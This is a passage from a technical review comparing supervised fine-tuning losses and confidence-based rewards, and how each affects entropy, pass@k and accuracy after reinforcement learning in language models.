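Σ q(v) [log p(v) − log p(y)],

where y is the demonstrated token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Setting β to 1 gives the cross-entropy update. As β approaches 0, GEM takes probability only from the model's top choice, and it stops once the demonstrated token is the top choice.

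The following table shows the direction of the update for four tokens when the third is the demonstrated token. Li and colleagues used β = 0.7 in their experiments.

| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy | GEM, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 3 (demonstrated) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.83 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Compared with cross-entropy, GEM applies a larger share of its reduction to the most likely alternative token and a smaller share to the least likely. Its updates also shrink faster as the model becomes more confident in the demonstrated token. If that token has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.1, cross-entropy raises the demonstrated token's logit by 0.1 units and GEM raises it by 0.04. At a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy raises it by 0.01 and GEM by 0.0014.

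Li and colleagues prove that if p_D is the distribution of the data, GEM's optimum is proportional to p_D^β, which is what a perfectly fitted model would produce at a temperature of 1/β, or about 1.43. The earlier teacher's 60–40 split between factoring and the quadratic formula would become 57–43 in the student. However, the proof assumes that every token has some probability in the data. When each problem comes with only one solution, the optimum for any β above zero still puts all the probability on that solution, and GEM only approaches it more slowly. How much variety remains therefore depends on how long training lasts.

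After three epochs on general chat data, Llama-3.1-8B had an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, the programming problems from the Codex paper, single-attempt accuracy was almost identical (32.6% and 32.7%), but pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with cross-entropy. The model also kept more of its earlier knowledge with GEM, losing an average of 0.3 points on six general benchmarks, compared with 1.5 with cross-entropy. These experiments tested repeated sampling, while two later papers ran reinforcement learning from GEM checkpoints and got conflicting results.

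### CurioSFT: imitating a warmer copy of the model

The most obvious way to preserve entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the loss. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, tried this first and found the bonus hard to tune. A small weight barely changed entropy, and a large one pushed some distributions close to uniform. An intermediate weight raised entropy but did not improve pass@32 on AIME 2024.

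An entropy bonus, like label smoothing, pulls every distribution towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary. This slightly lowered average accuracy on three knowledge and reasoning tests outside mathematics, from 51.3% with ordinary SFT to 50.4% with the bonus. Applying the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave an accuracy of 52.3%.

Wang and colleagues' own method, CurioSFT, pulls the model towards a copy of itself at a higher temperature. Because a higher temperature keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, most of the extra probability goes to tokens that were already fairly likely. They prove that, of all distributions with the same increase in entropy, the higher-temperature one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

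For each token in a demonstration, the method works as follows:

1. The copy computes its next-token distribution and the entropy H of that distribution.
2. A formula sets the desired increase in entropy, Δ = 0.5 / (1 + exp(−2(H − 1.2))), in nats.
3. A search finds the temperature between 1.1 and 1.5 that brings the copy's entropy closest to H + Δ.
4. The loss adds half the squared difference between the model's log-probability and the copy's to the usual cross-entropy.

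Every five updates, the copy's parameters move part of the way towards the model's. This keeps the target from changing too quickly.

The formula sets the target entropy only 0.04 nats above the copy's where the copy's entropy is near zero, and 0.42 nats above it where the copy's entropy is 2 nats. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83 nats and the target is 0.99. The search hits its maximum temperature of 1.5 before reaching the target. At that temperature, the entropy is 0.97 nats and the probabilities change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 56%, 29% and 15%.

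Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. They compared CurioSFT with three other losses, GEM, DFT and PSFT. DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and PSFT limits how far the policy can move in one update. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

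| SFT loss | Entropy before RL (nats) | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT's lead over cross-entropy grew from 2.5 points before reinforcement learning to 5.0 points after it. The lead also grew with two other models, from 1.6 to 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 0.5 to 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This pattern is consistent with CurioSFT preserving something that GRPO could use. CurioSFT takes about 25% more time per SFT step.

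The results only weakly support the idea that entropy explains the differences in performance. GEM had by far the highest entropy but finished 2.5 points below CurioSFT. PSFT had almost the same entropy as cross-entropy SFT but finished 3.1 points above it. A version of CurioSFT with a fixed temperature of 1.3 had slightly higher entropy than the full method (0.45 nats) but lower accuracy before reinforcement learning (49.8%). The original model's entropy was only 0.15 nats, and even ordinary SFT roughly doubled it.

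### SED-SFT: a penalty at selected tokens

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, also try to preserve variety only where the text could reasonably continue in several ways. Their loss for a demonstrated token with probability p is

−log p + M(p − ½)².

The switch M is 1 at positions where the model's two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. In the best setting, the threshold selects about 30% of positions. The loss is unchanged at the other positions, such as the middle of a fixed phrase, where an alternative would probably be a mistake.

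Chen and colleagues call the second term an entropy penalty, but it depends only on the probability of the demonstrated token, so it does not affect which alternatives receive the remaining probability. The penalty is also mild. At a probability of 0.9, the combined loss raises the token's logit by 0.028 units, compared with 0.1 for cross-entropy. At 0.3, the penalty increases the upward push from 0.70 to 0.78. The combined loss is still lowest at a probability of 1, so SED-SFT, like GEM, slows the approach to certainty but does not change the endpoint.

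The team fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples and then ran GRPO on 2,069 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, before RL | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| GEM | 40.9% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| DFT | 54.2% | 55.4% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
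| SED-SFT at all positions | 42.2% | 56.6% | 21.5% | 35.1% |
| SED-SFT | 42.3% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 37.7% |

Models trained with SED-SFT were slightly less accurate than those trained with cross-entropy before reinforcement learning and more accurate afterwards. This was true of both models tested, so higher initial accuracy cannot explain SED-SFT's result. DFT was the most accurate before reinforcement learning and the least accurate afterwards. It also produced the least varied answers. On AIME problems, the Llama model's self-BLEU (lower means more varied) was 51.3 with DFT, 43.1 with cross-entropy, 38.5 with GEM and 35.6 with SED-SFT.

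These results fit the exploration account well except for GEM, which produced more varied answers than cross-entropy but had 3.0 points lower final accuracy with Llama. Wang and colleagues, however, found that GEM finished 2.5 points ahead of cross-entropy. The two studies used different models, demonstrations and reinforcement learning problems, so it is unclear why GEM helped in only one of them.

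SED-SFT's gain also depends on its settings. Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of settings with the Llama model. The best reached 37.7% after reinforcement learning and another reached 36.9%, but the other four ranged from 34.2% to 35.7%, no better than cross-entropy. Some of the best combination's lead may be luck, since the team compared the settings on the same benchmarks it used for the main result.

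### Direct coverage optimisation

Losses can also target coverage. Once a response is likely enough to appear within a given number of samples, making it more likely does nothing for coverage. Direct coverage optimisation, which researchers introduced in 2025, builds this idea into the loss. As Malladi and colleagues describe it, the loss for a demonstrated response with probability p is

−log(1 − (1 − p)ᴷ).

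The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that at least one of K samples matches the response. Compared with cross-entropy, the gradient is weaker by a factor of

Kp(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ).

With K = 16, this factor is 0.93 when the response has a probability of 0.01, 0.40 at 0.1 and 0.02 at 0.3. Training on a response therefore almost stops once 16 samples would very probably include it.

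This works best when the response is short, such as a final answer. The exact text of a long solution has such a low probability that the factor stays close to 1, so the loss behaves almost exactly like cross-entropy.

### TailSFT: dropping the demonstrations that have improved most

TailSFT avoids this problem by measuring how far the loss on each demonstration has fallen since training began. Before training, it records the original model's average loss per token on every demonstration. At each step, it drops the demonstrations in the batch whose loss has fallen most and trains on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy. For instance, it would drop a demonstration whose loss had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 before one whose loss had fallen from 0.25 to 0.20, although the second has the lower loss. In the main experiments, TailSFT either dropped a quarter of each batch throughout training or gradually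 increased the dropped share from zero to a half.

The starting point matters because the original model may already divide probability well among correct solutions. Suppose it gives 25% to each of two correct solutions and 50% to errors, and a small dataset by chance includes the first solution three times and the second once. Cross-entropy is minimized by a 75–25 split. A rule that stops training on a solution once its probability has doubled would lead to a 50–50 split.

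Malladi and colleagues prove a general result for an idealised case in which the ideal policy is the original model with all wrong responses removed. The best setting of the relative rule then covers the ideal policy at least as well as cross-entropy does, and at least as well as any rule that stops at a fixed probability. The proof shows only that such a setting exists, so developers would still have to find it.

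The team first tested filtering on small synthetic graphs, each with eight valid paths from start to finish. They pre-trained a small transformer on randomly chosen valid paths, then used SFT to teach it to choose one particular path according to one of two rules. A hard-to-compute property of the graph determined which rule applied, and one rule applied more often than the other.

A model that cannot tell which rule applies gets the best single-attempt accuracy by always following the more common one. If that rule applied to 75% of graphs, this model would score 0.75 at both pass@1 and pass@8, while a model that chose between the rules at random would score 0.5 at pass@1 and 0.996 at pass@8. In the experiment, ordinary SFT likewise had the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but TailSFT and two simpler filters had a much higher pass@8. TailSFT did slightly worse than the simpler filters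 because every graph had the same room for improvement, so the comparison with the starting point added only noise.

In the main experiments, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than ordinary SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, but its effects on pass@1 were mixed. The largest gain in pass@16 was 16.8 points, on a test of predicting a program's output. The team then ran GRPO from several of these checkpoints, with four rollouts per prompt. Each cell gives the ordinary SFT result first and the TailSFT result second, in percent.

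| SFT data and benchmark | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 24.8 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 15.2 / 18.3 | 14.4 / 15.6 |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0 / 51.4 | 74.7 / 78.8 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 76.3 |

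TailSFT led to higher accuracy after reinforcement learning in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the three programming comparisons, it had lower accuracy but higher pass@16 before reinforcement learning, so choosing the starting checkpoint by accuracy would have led to lower final accuracy.

### Whether a lower learning rate would do the same

The BigCode and Magicoder comparisons are confounded by learning rate, which was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary SFT and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for TailSFT. Malladi and colleagues also report results at equal rates. The table gives pass@16 on MBPP+ before reinforcement learning, in percent. The filter used for BigCode gradually comes to drop half of each batch, while the one used for Magicoder drops a constant quarter.

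| Learning rate | BigCode, no filter | BigCode, filter | Magicoder, no filter | Magicoder, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 76.7 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 78.7 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 74.7 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 75.9 |

Lowering the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵ raised pass@16 more than filtering did, and at that rate filtering made almost no difference. The filter may therefore mainly repair damage caused by a high learning rate. However, the runs at lower rates were less accurate on single attempts. Without a filter, pass@1 at the lowest rate was 47.5% for BigCode and 53.1% for Magicoder, compared with 51.4% and 54.6% for the TailSFT checkpoints used for GRPO. The team did not report GRPO runs from the lower-rate checkpoints, so it is unknown which would have scored higher after GRPO.

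The mathematics and OpenCodeInstruct comparisons used equal learning rates, so they are better evidence for TailSFT. Their gains in accuracy after GRPO were smaller, from 1.2 to 2.6 points. The three random seeds behind each figure varied only the sampling of test answers, so the reported error margins do not show how much results might vary between training runs.

Malladi and colleagues also propose a coverage ratio to predict where TailSFT will help. They calculate it using only problems on which the original model's pass@16 is between 5% and 95%. For each problem, they estimate pass@16 before and after ordinary SFT from the success rate at each point. They then divide the sum of the decreases in pass@16 by the sum of the increases.

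Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and SFT changes the success rates to 1% and 10%. Mean accuracy rises from 5% to 5.5%, but estimated pass@16 falls by 0.41 on one problem and rises by 0.25 on the other, so the ratio of loss to gain is 1.6. Of the 11 combinations with a ratio above 1, TailSFT raised pass@16 on these problems in ten and left it about the same in one. This is encouraging, but the ratio and the measured gain are both calculated from the same ordinary SFT runs. A run that happened to do badly would raise both, so the ratio needs to be tested on new runs.

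### PEAR: favouring demonstrations the model could finish

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* starts from the mismatch between the teacher's text and the text the student later writes itself. A demonstrated step may be useless to the student if the student would never continue it as the teacher did. The paper's method, PEAR, therefore weights the loss on each token by how likely the student is to write the rest of the demonstration, relative to the teacher:

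Gₜ = γᵀ⁻ᵗ Π π(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) / π_D(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁),

where π is the student, π_D is the teacher, T is the length of the demonstration and the product runs over the tokens after position t. The discount γ is 0.999.

The product could easily become enormous or vanish, so the algorithm works with logarithms and limits them:

1. The teacher computes the probability of every token in the demonstration, which it has to do only once.
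2. For each token, the algorithm takes the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's, and limits it to the range from −0.08 to 0.3.
3. Working backwards from the end, it adds up these values for all later tokens and includes the discount.
4. It limits the total to the range from −10 to 5, converts it back from a logarithm, and multiplies the token's cross-entropy loss by the result.

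The limits greatly reduce how much a few tokens can change a weight. Suppose the teacher gives the last two tokens of a demonstration probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The token before them would get a weight of 0.03 without limits, but gets 0.85 with them. It takes about 125 tokens at the lower limit to bring a weight down to its minimum of 0.00005, so PEAR responds mainly to sustained disagreement over many tokens. If the student gives much lower probabilities than the teacher throughout a long solution, the opening gets almost no weight and the last few tokens get a weight close to 1.

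In the experiments, Qwen3-8B generated about 100,000 correct demonstrations for mathematics and as many for logic puzzles. The team fine-tuned student models for one epoch and then ran GRPO with the same settings for every loss. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after GRPO. It includes a simpler loss that weights each token by the probability ratio for that token alone.

| Student | Cross-entropy | Weight from the token alone | PEAR |
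|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 38% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36% | 30% | 41% |

PEAR improved accuracy by three to five points, while the simpler loss usually lowered it. This supports the idea that the rest of the demonstration matters. PEAR also helped when the team trained students on one collection of logic puzzles and ran reinforcement learning on another, with gains of 4.7 to 25.2 points. PEAR needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often do not release, but on logic puzzles the probabilities from a related open model, Qwen3-32B, worked about as well.

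The largest gain in mathematics came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. Its average accuracy after GRPO was 39% with PEAR and 14% with cross-entropy. Its pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 35% with PEAR and 5% with cross-entropy, a difference of nine problems out of 30. But this model scored only 36% on MATH-500 after cross-entropy SFT and GRPO, while the other three models scored 63% to 78%. Its large gain may therefore be mostly due to how badly cross-entropy SFT worked for it. The other three models gained between 0 and 14 points in pass@8 on AIME 2025 with PEAR.

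The puzzle results are noisier still. Scores mostly move in steps of 1.25 points, as they would on a test of 80 puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the paper lists two PEAR results after GRPO, 22.5% and 45.0%, one below and one above the 30.0% for cross-entropy. A version of PEAR that gives the same weight to all tokens in a block of eight scored 68.8%. Because versions of the same method differ this much, the size of PEAR's advantage on puzzles is very uncertain.

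### What the gains after reinforcement learning follow

Entropy has the least support as an explanation of accuracy after reinforcement learning. Across the five losses that Wang and colleagues compared, that accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.6 with entropy and 0.9 with accuracy before reinforcement learning. But initial accuracy is no better as a general explanation, because in Chen and colleagues' experiments the most accurate starting point finished last with both models.

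The case for pass@k rests mainly on TailSFT. Across its three programming comparisons, larger gains in pass@16 before reinforcement learning went with larger gains in accuracy after it. The OpenCodeInstruct comparison is the most useful because its learning rates were equal. There, TailSFT was 2.4 points behind on pass@1 before reinforcement learning and 1.6 points ahead after it. However, its initial advantage in pass@16 was only 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 2.6), so higher coverage may not be the reason.

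In PEAR's puzzle experiments, by contrast, several other losses gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base a higher pass@128 before reinforcement learning (55% to 60%, compared with 31% and 33% in the two PEAR runs) but a lower final score than the better PEAR run. These measurements are unreliable, though. In one PEAR run, pass@128 was lower than pass@8, which could not happen if both came from the same samples.

The new losses may help simply because they keep the model closer to where it started. GEM moves the parameters less than cross-entropy does, PSFT limits each change to the policy, and the lower learning rate in the TailSFT experiments preserved coverage without any new loss. But a direct penalty for moving away from the original model has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy after SFT from 48.5% to 46.6% and did not preserve entropy. In the PEAR paper's puzzle experiments,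 the outcome depended on the penalty's strength.

| SFT loss, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@8 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.0% | 57.5% |
| With KL penalty, strength 0.03 | 42.8% | 67.5% |
| With KL penalty, strength 0.3 | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| With KL penalty, strength 1.0 | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| PEAR, better run | 45.0% | 70.0% |

A mild penalty did almost as well as PEAR, while stronger ones probably kept the model from learning enough from the demonstrations. PEAR moved the parameters further from the original model than ordinary SFT did, and reinforcement learning then had to move them less. Staying close to the starting point therefore cannot explain all the gains. Still, a mild penalty or a lower learning rate is a simple alternative worth trying before adopting a new loss.

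## Evidence that higher entropy is not always better

Researchers have improved accuracy by making a model's starting distribution more concentrated, and by rewarding confidence without checking whether the answers were correct. These results are strong evidence against treating entropy as a measure of exploration. They are weaker evidence against preserving coverage, because most of the studies either did not report pass@k or found that it was about the same in the more confident model.

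### A more precise starting distribution

The most direct evidence comes from a pre-training study. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with several versions of the next-token loss, then applied GRPO without a separate SFT stage.

They treat each next-token prediction as a reinforcement learning episode with a single action. Seen this way, cross-entropy gives a reward of 1/p for drawing the correct token, where p is that token's probability, and 0 for drawing any other. Wu and colleagues change the reward for the correct token to

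(1/p)^((1 − p)^β).

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. A negative β increases the reward, which concentrates the distribution, and a positive β reduces it. In practice, the change multiplies each token's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1 − (1 − p)^β), which has these values at the two settings they tested:

| Probability of the correct token | β = −0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
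| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.93 |

Two other versions keep β at 0 and change the reward for wrong tokens. One gives a reward of −0.1 to every wrong token outside the model's 100 most likely tokens, which amounts to a penalty of 0.1 times the combined probability of this "tail". The other gives a reward of +0.1 to wrong tokens in the top 100.

The team pre-trained two standard models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and three mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their 5, 10 or 20 billion parameters for each token. The 4B, 10B and 20B models went through all three training stages: pre-training on 500 billion tokens, training on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning content, and 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics.

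All versions predicted text about equally well by the end of pre-training, but entropy was clearly lower with β = −0.25 and higher with β = 0.5. In the models trained with β = 0.5, however, entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning and responses became much shorter.

The table gives averages in percent. The scores before reinforcement learning cover four mathematics benchmarks and the scores after it cover six, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

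| Model | β | Pass@64 before RL | Accuracy after RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | −0.25 | 55.0 | 21.3 | 50.4 |
| 4B | 0 | 55.9 | 20.5 | 51.0 |
| 4B | 0.5 | 54.7 | 21.4 | 50.1 |
| 10B | −0.25 | 55.5 | 16.2 | 50.8 |
| 10B | 0 | 55.7 | 14.4 | 47.5 |
| 10B | 0.5 | 54.9 | 14.5 | 49.6 |
| 20B | −0.25 | 66.8 | 36.1 | 67.5 |
| 20B | 0 | 63.1 | 34.8 | 65.6 |
| 20B | 0.5 | 64.8 | 32.4 | 68.0 |

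Wu and colleagues conclude that a precise starting distribution is better for reinforcement learning than a high-entropy one. Results from the two larger models support this: their final accuracy was 1.7 and 3.7 points higher at β = −0.25 than at β = 0.5. In the 4B model, the two settings tied and both beat cross-entropy. The 20B model's final pass@64 was highest at β = 0.5, but only by half a point. In the β = −0.25 run, that score moved by more than two points between steps 900 and 1,000. The paper reports only one run per setting, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

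At all three sizes, the higher-entropy models (β = 0.5) had slightly lower pass@64 before reinforcement learning than the models with β = −0.25. Higher entropy therefore did not mean higher coverage, as measured by pass@64, and entropy was the worse predictor of accuracy after reinforcement learning. Coverage does not fully explain that accuracy either, since the 10B models with β = −0.25 and β = 0 started with almost the same pass@64 and finished 1.8 points apart.

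### Entropy spent on useless tokens

One explanation is that much of the extra entropy goes to tokens that don't help reach a correct answer. The tail penalty tests this because it removes probability from very unlikely tokens but not from plausible ones. Compared with cross-entropy, it raised accuracy after reinforcement learning by 0.8, 2.1 and 1.2 points in the 4B, 10B and 20B models, and pass@64 by 0.2, 2.4 and 2.0 points. It was the only version that improved both scores at every size.

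The bonus for wrong tokens in the top 100 was less useful, changing final accuracy by +0.7, +0.4 and −0.7 points. The top 100 is a loose standard of plausibility, since at many positions only two or three continuations make sense.

Wu and colleagues describe the tail penalty as a way to promote precision and keep local entropy high, and it prevented entropy from collapsing during reinforcement learning. Its success is therefore poor evidence that low entropy is itself beneficial. Both this success and the failure of label smoothing, which spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, fit the view that the location of the entropy matters more than the amount.

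### Rewarding confidence without correct answers

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used low entropy as the only reward. Its method, RENT, runs GRPO without reference answers and rewards each response with its negative mean token entropy. If one response averages 0.2 nats per token and another 0.4, the update favours the first, even if its answer is wrong.

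RENT raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The six models were all instruction-tuned: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, and four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, two of them specialised in mathematics. Some of the gain could come from learning to present answers properly, so control runs used GRPO with a reward for correct formatting alone. RENT did better than this control in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the models, including on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

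| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Format reward | RENT | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 45.8 | 51.8 | 22.1 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| GPQA | 31.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 20.6 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

GSM8K is the only benchmark with separate training and test questions. On the others, the models trained on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. The gains on GSM8K were much smaller. Mistral improved by 11.1 points, but the other five models improved by only 0.2 to 1.1, and for three of them the format reward worked better. RENT's results are good evidence that a model can improve its answers to the questions it trains on, but weaker evidence that it learns to reason better in general.

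Prabhudesai and colleagues also measured how the correlation between confidence and correctness varies over the course of a response. It was highest near the end and low at the beginning. This allows for the possibility that a model benefits from uncertainty while choosing an approach and from confidence while finishing the solution.

### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

Prabhudesai and colleagues did not report pass@k, which matters because sharpening can raise accuracy while reducing coverage. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time. On a second problem, it is right 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Its mean accuracy is 40% and its mean pass@8 is 92%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will solve the first problem every time and the second never. Accuracy rises to 50%, but pass@8 falls to 50%, and neither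 problem can produce a GRPO group with both correct and incorrect answers.

According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026), all rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, push it towards this kind of sharpening. Sharpening helps where the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly where it doesn't. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes related work in which researchers reduced entropy in three ways: by fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, by reinforcement learning, and by adjusting the logits during generation. Adjusting the logits leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any benefit must come from abilities the model already had.

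The pre-training results do not show this trade-off. Compared with cross-entropy, β = −0.25 lowered pass@64 after reinforcement learning by 0.6 points in the 4B model and raised it by 3.2 and 2.0 points in the two larger models. A loss in pass@k is a plausible objection to confidence rewards, but it doesn't explain why a more precise starting distribution helps.

### Short runs, answer formats and model families

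Gains from confidence rewards often disappear with more training. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three such rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes below its starting level.

They also separated correctness from formatting. The table counts Qwen2.5-3B's answers to about 496 problems from MATH-500.

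| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the number of correct answers in the right format rose by 28, but the total number of correct answers did not rise. By step 40, that total had fallen by about 30. The paper gives the last total as 235, but this is the number of wrong answers. Connecting words such as "but" and "because" also became rarer, as one would expect if the reward suppresses the high-entropy forking tokens described earlier.

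Collapse can be much more drastic. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that entropy minimisation made repetition worse until, after a few updates, the model produced the same character whatever the prompt. Such text is almost perfectly predictable, so it receives a nearly perfect reward under this objective.

RENT's steadier results may be partly due to its small training sets, which had only 30 problems for AIME and 500 for MATH-500. He et al. found that confidence rewards consistently made performance rise and then collapse, with the timing determined mainly by the model rather than by engineering choices. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided the collapse.

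Training a model to be more confident helps some starting models more than others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture in this way. Models that started with an entropy of 0.49 or more improved considerably, while those that started at 0.44 or less hardly improved. This suggests that the training helps most when a model starts with enough uncertainty to reduce. But mixtures with a larger share of the instruction-tuned model also have better formatting before training, which leaves them less to gain.

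These effects are not confined to Qwen, since Mistral and Llama also improved with RENT. But in the *No Free Lunch* experiments, only the mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout training. Extensive training in a subject probably makes a model's most likely answers more reliable, so sharpening does less harm.

### Whether entropy causes performance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used random rewards to study the causal question. Each rollout got a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss, so the rewards contained no information about correctness. Earlier researchers had found that such training still improved Qwen's mathematics models, and they attributed the improvement to clipping, which favours tokens that are already likely.

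Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with clipping and several times without. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping, whereas clipping could make it decline. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, so it is unlikely to be the source of the gains.

The rise in entropy needs explaining, because the covariance formula of Cui and colleagues predicts no change when rewards are unrelated to token probabilities. That formula ignores smaller, second-order effects. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities b and 1 − b, Chen, Li and colleagues show that the expected change in entropy without clipping has the opposite sign to

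1 + (1 − 2b) log(b / (1 − b)).

Random updates therefore lower entropy on average when the likelier token's probability is below about 0.82, and raise it when that probability is higher. This is because any change to an even split between two tokens lowers entropy, but when one token is nearly certain, entropy has more room to rise than to fall.

Results varied for other models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, then deteriorated sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. On harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress in 20 passes through the data, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the stronger QwQ-32B improved early on. In one run on difficult problems, the policy settled into a low-entropy state without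 becoming more accurate.

Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship. The experiments support this, since accuracy sometimes improved as entropy rose and sometimes failed to improve as it fell. This conclusion still allows for entropy to affect performance under some conditions or alongside other factors. Switching off clipping also removes a limit on the size of updates, so entropy is not the only thing that changes.

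Random rewards also remove the main reason to explore. Ordinary GRPO strongly reinforces a rare correct solution, but with random rewards, a correct solution is no more likely to be reinforced than a mistake. The experiment therefore cannot show whether entropy helps when the rewards are accurate. The entropy bonus that Jin and colleagues added to GRPO is a closer test, and it barely changed average accuracy.

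It is also unclear why random rewards help. Chen, Li and colleagues model their effect by how much reward the correct rollouts lose. With accurate rewards, the correct rollouts in a group of 16 would score a combined 1.75 above the group mean if 14 were correct, and 4 above it if eight were correct. Random rewards bring the expected total to zero in both cases, so a strong model, which gets more rollouts correct, loses less. This could explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why their accuracy would rise.

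Formatting may explain part of the gain from rewarding confidence. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards, its average over five benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same as with the format reward. RENT, which rewards confidence, reached 57.7%, so rewarding confidence helped more than rewarding format.

### Which results conflict with preserving diversity

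The confidence-reward experiments are compatible with the case for preserving diversity because they concern a different stage. Sharpening a finished model may help a developer who wants its best single answer, but a model being prepared for GRPO still needs to produce both successful and failed rollouts on the same prompt. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, report that models whose entropy they controlled during reinforcement learning performed better and remained easier to train on new tasks, a second benefit that a short run measuring only accuracy would not detect.

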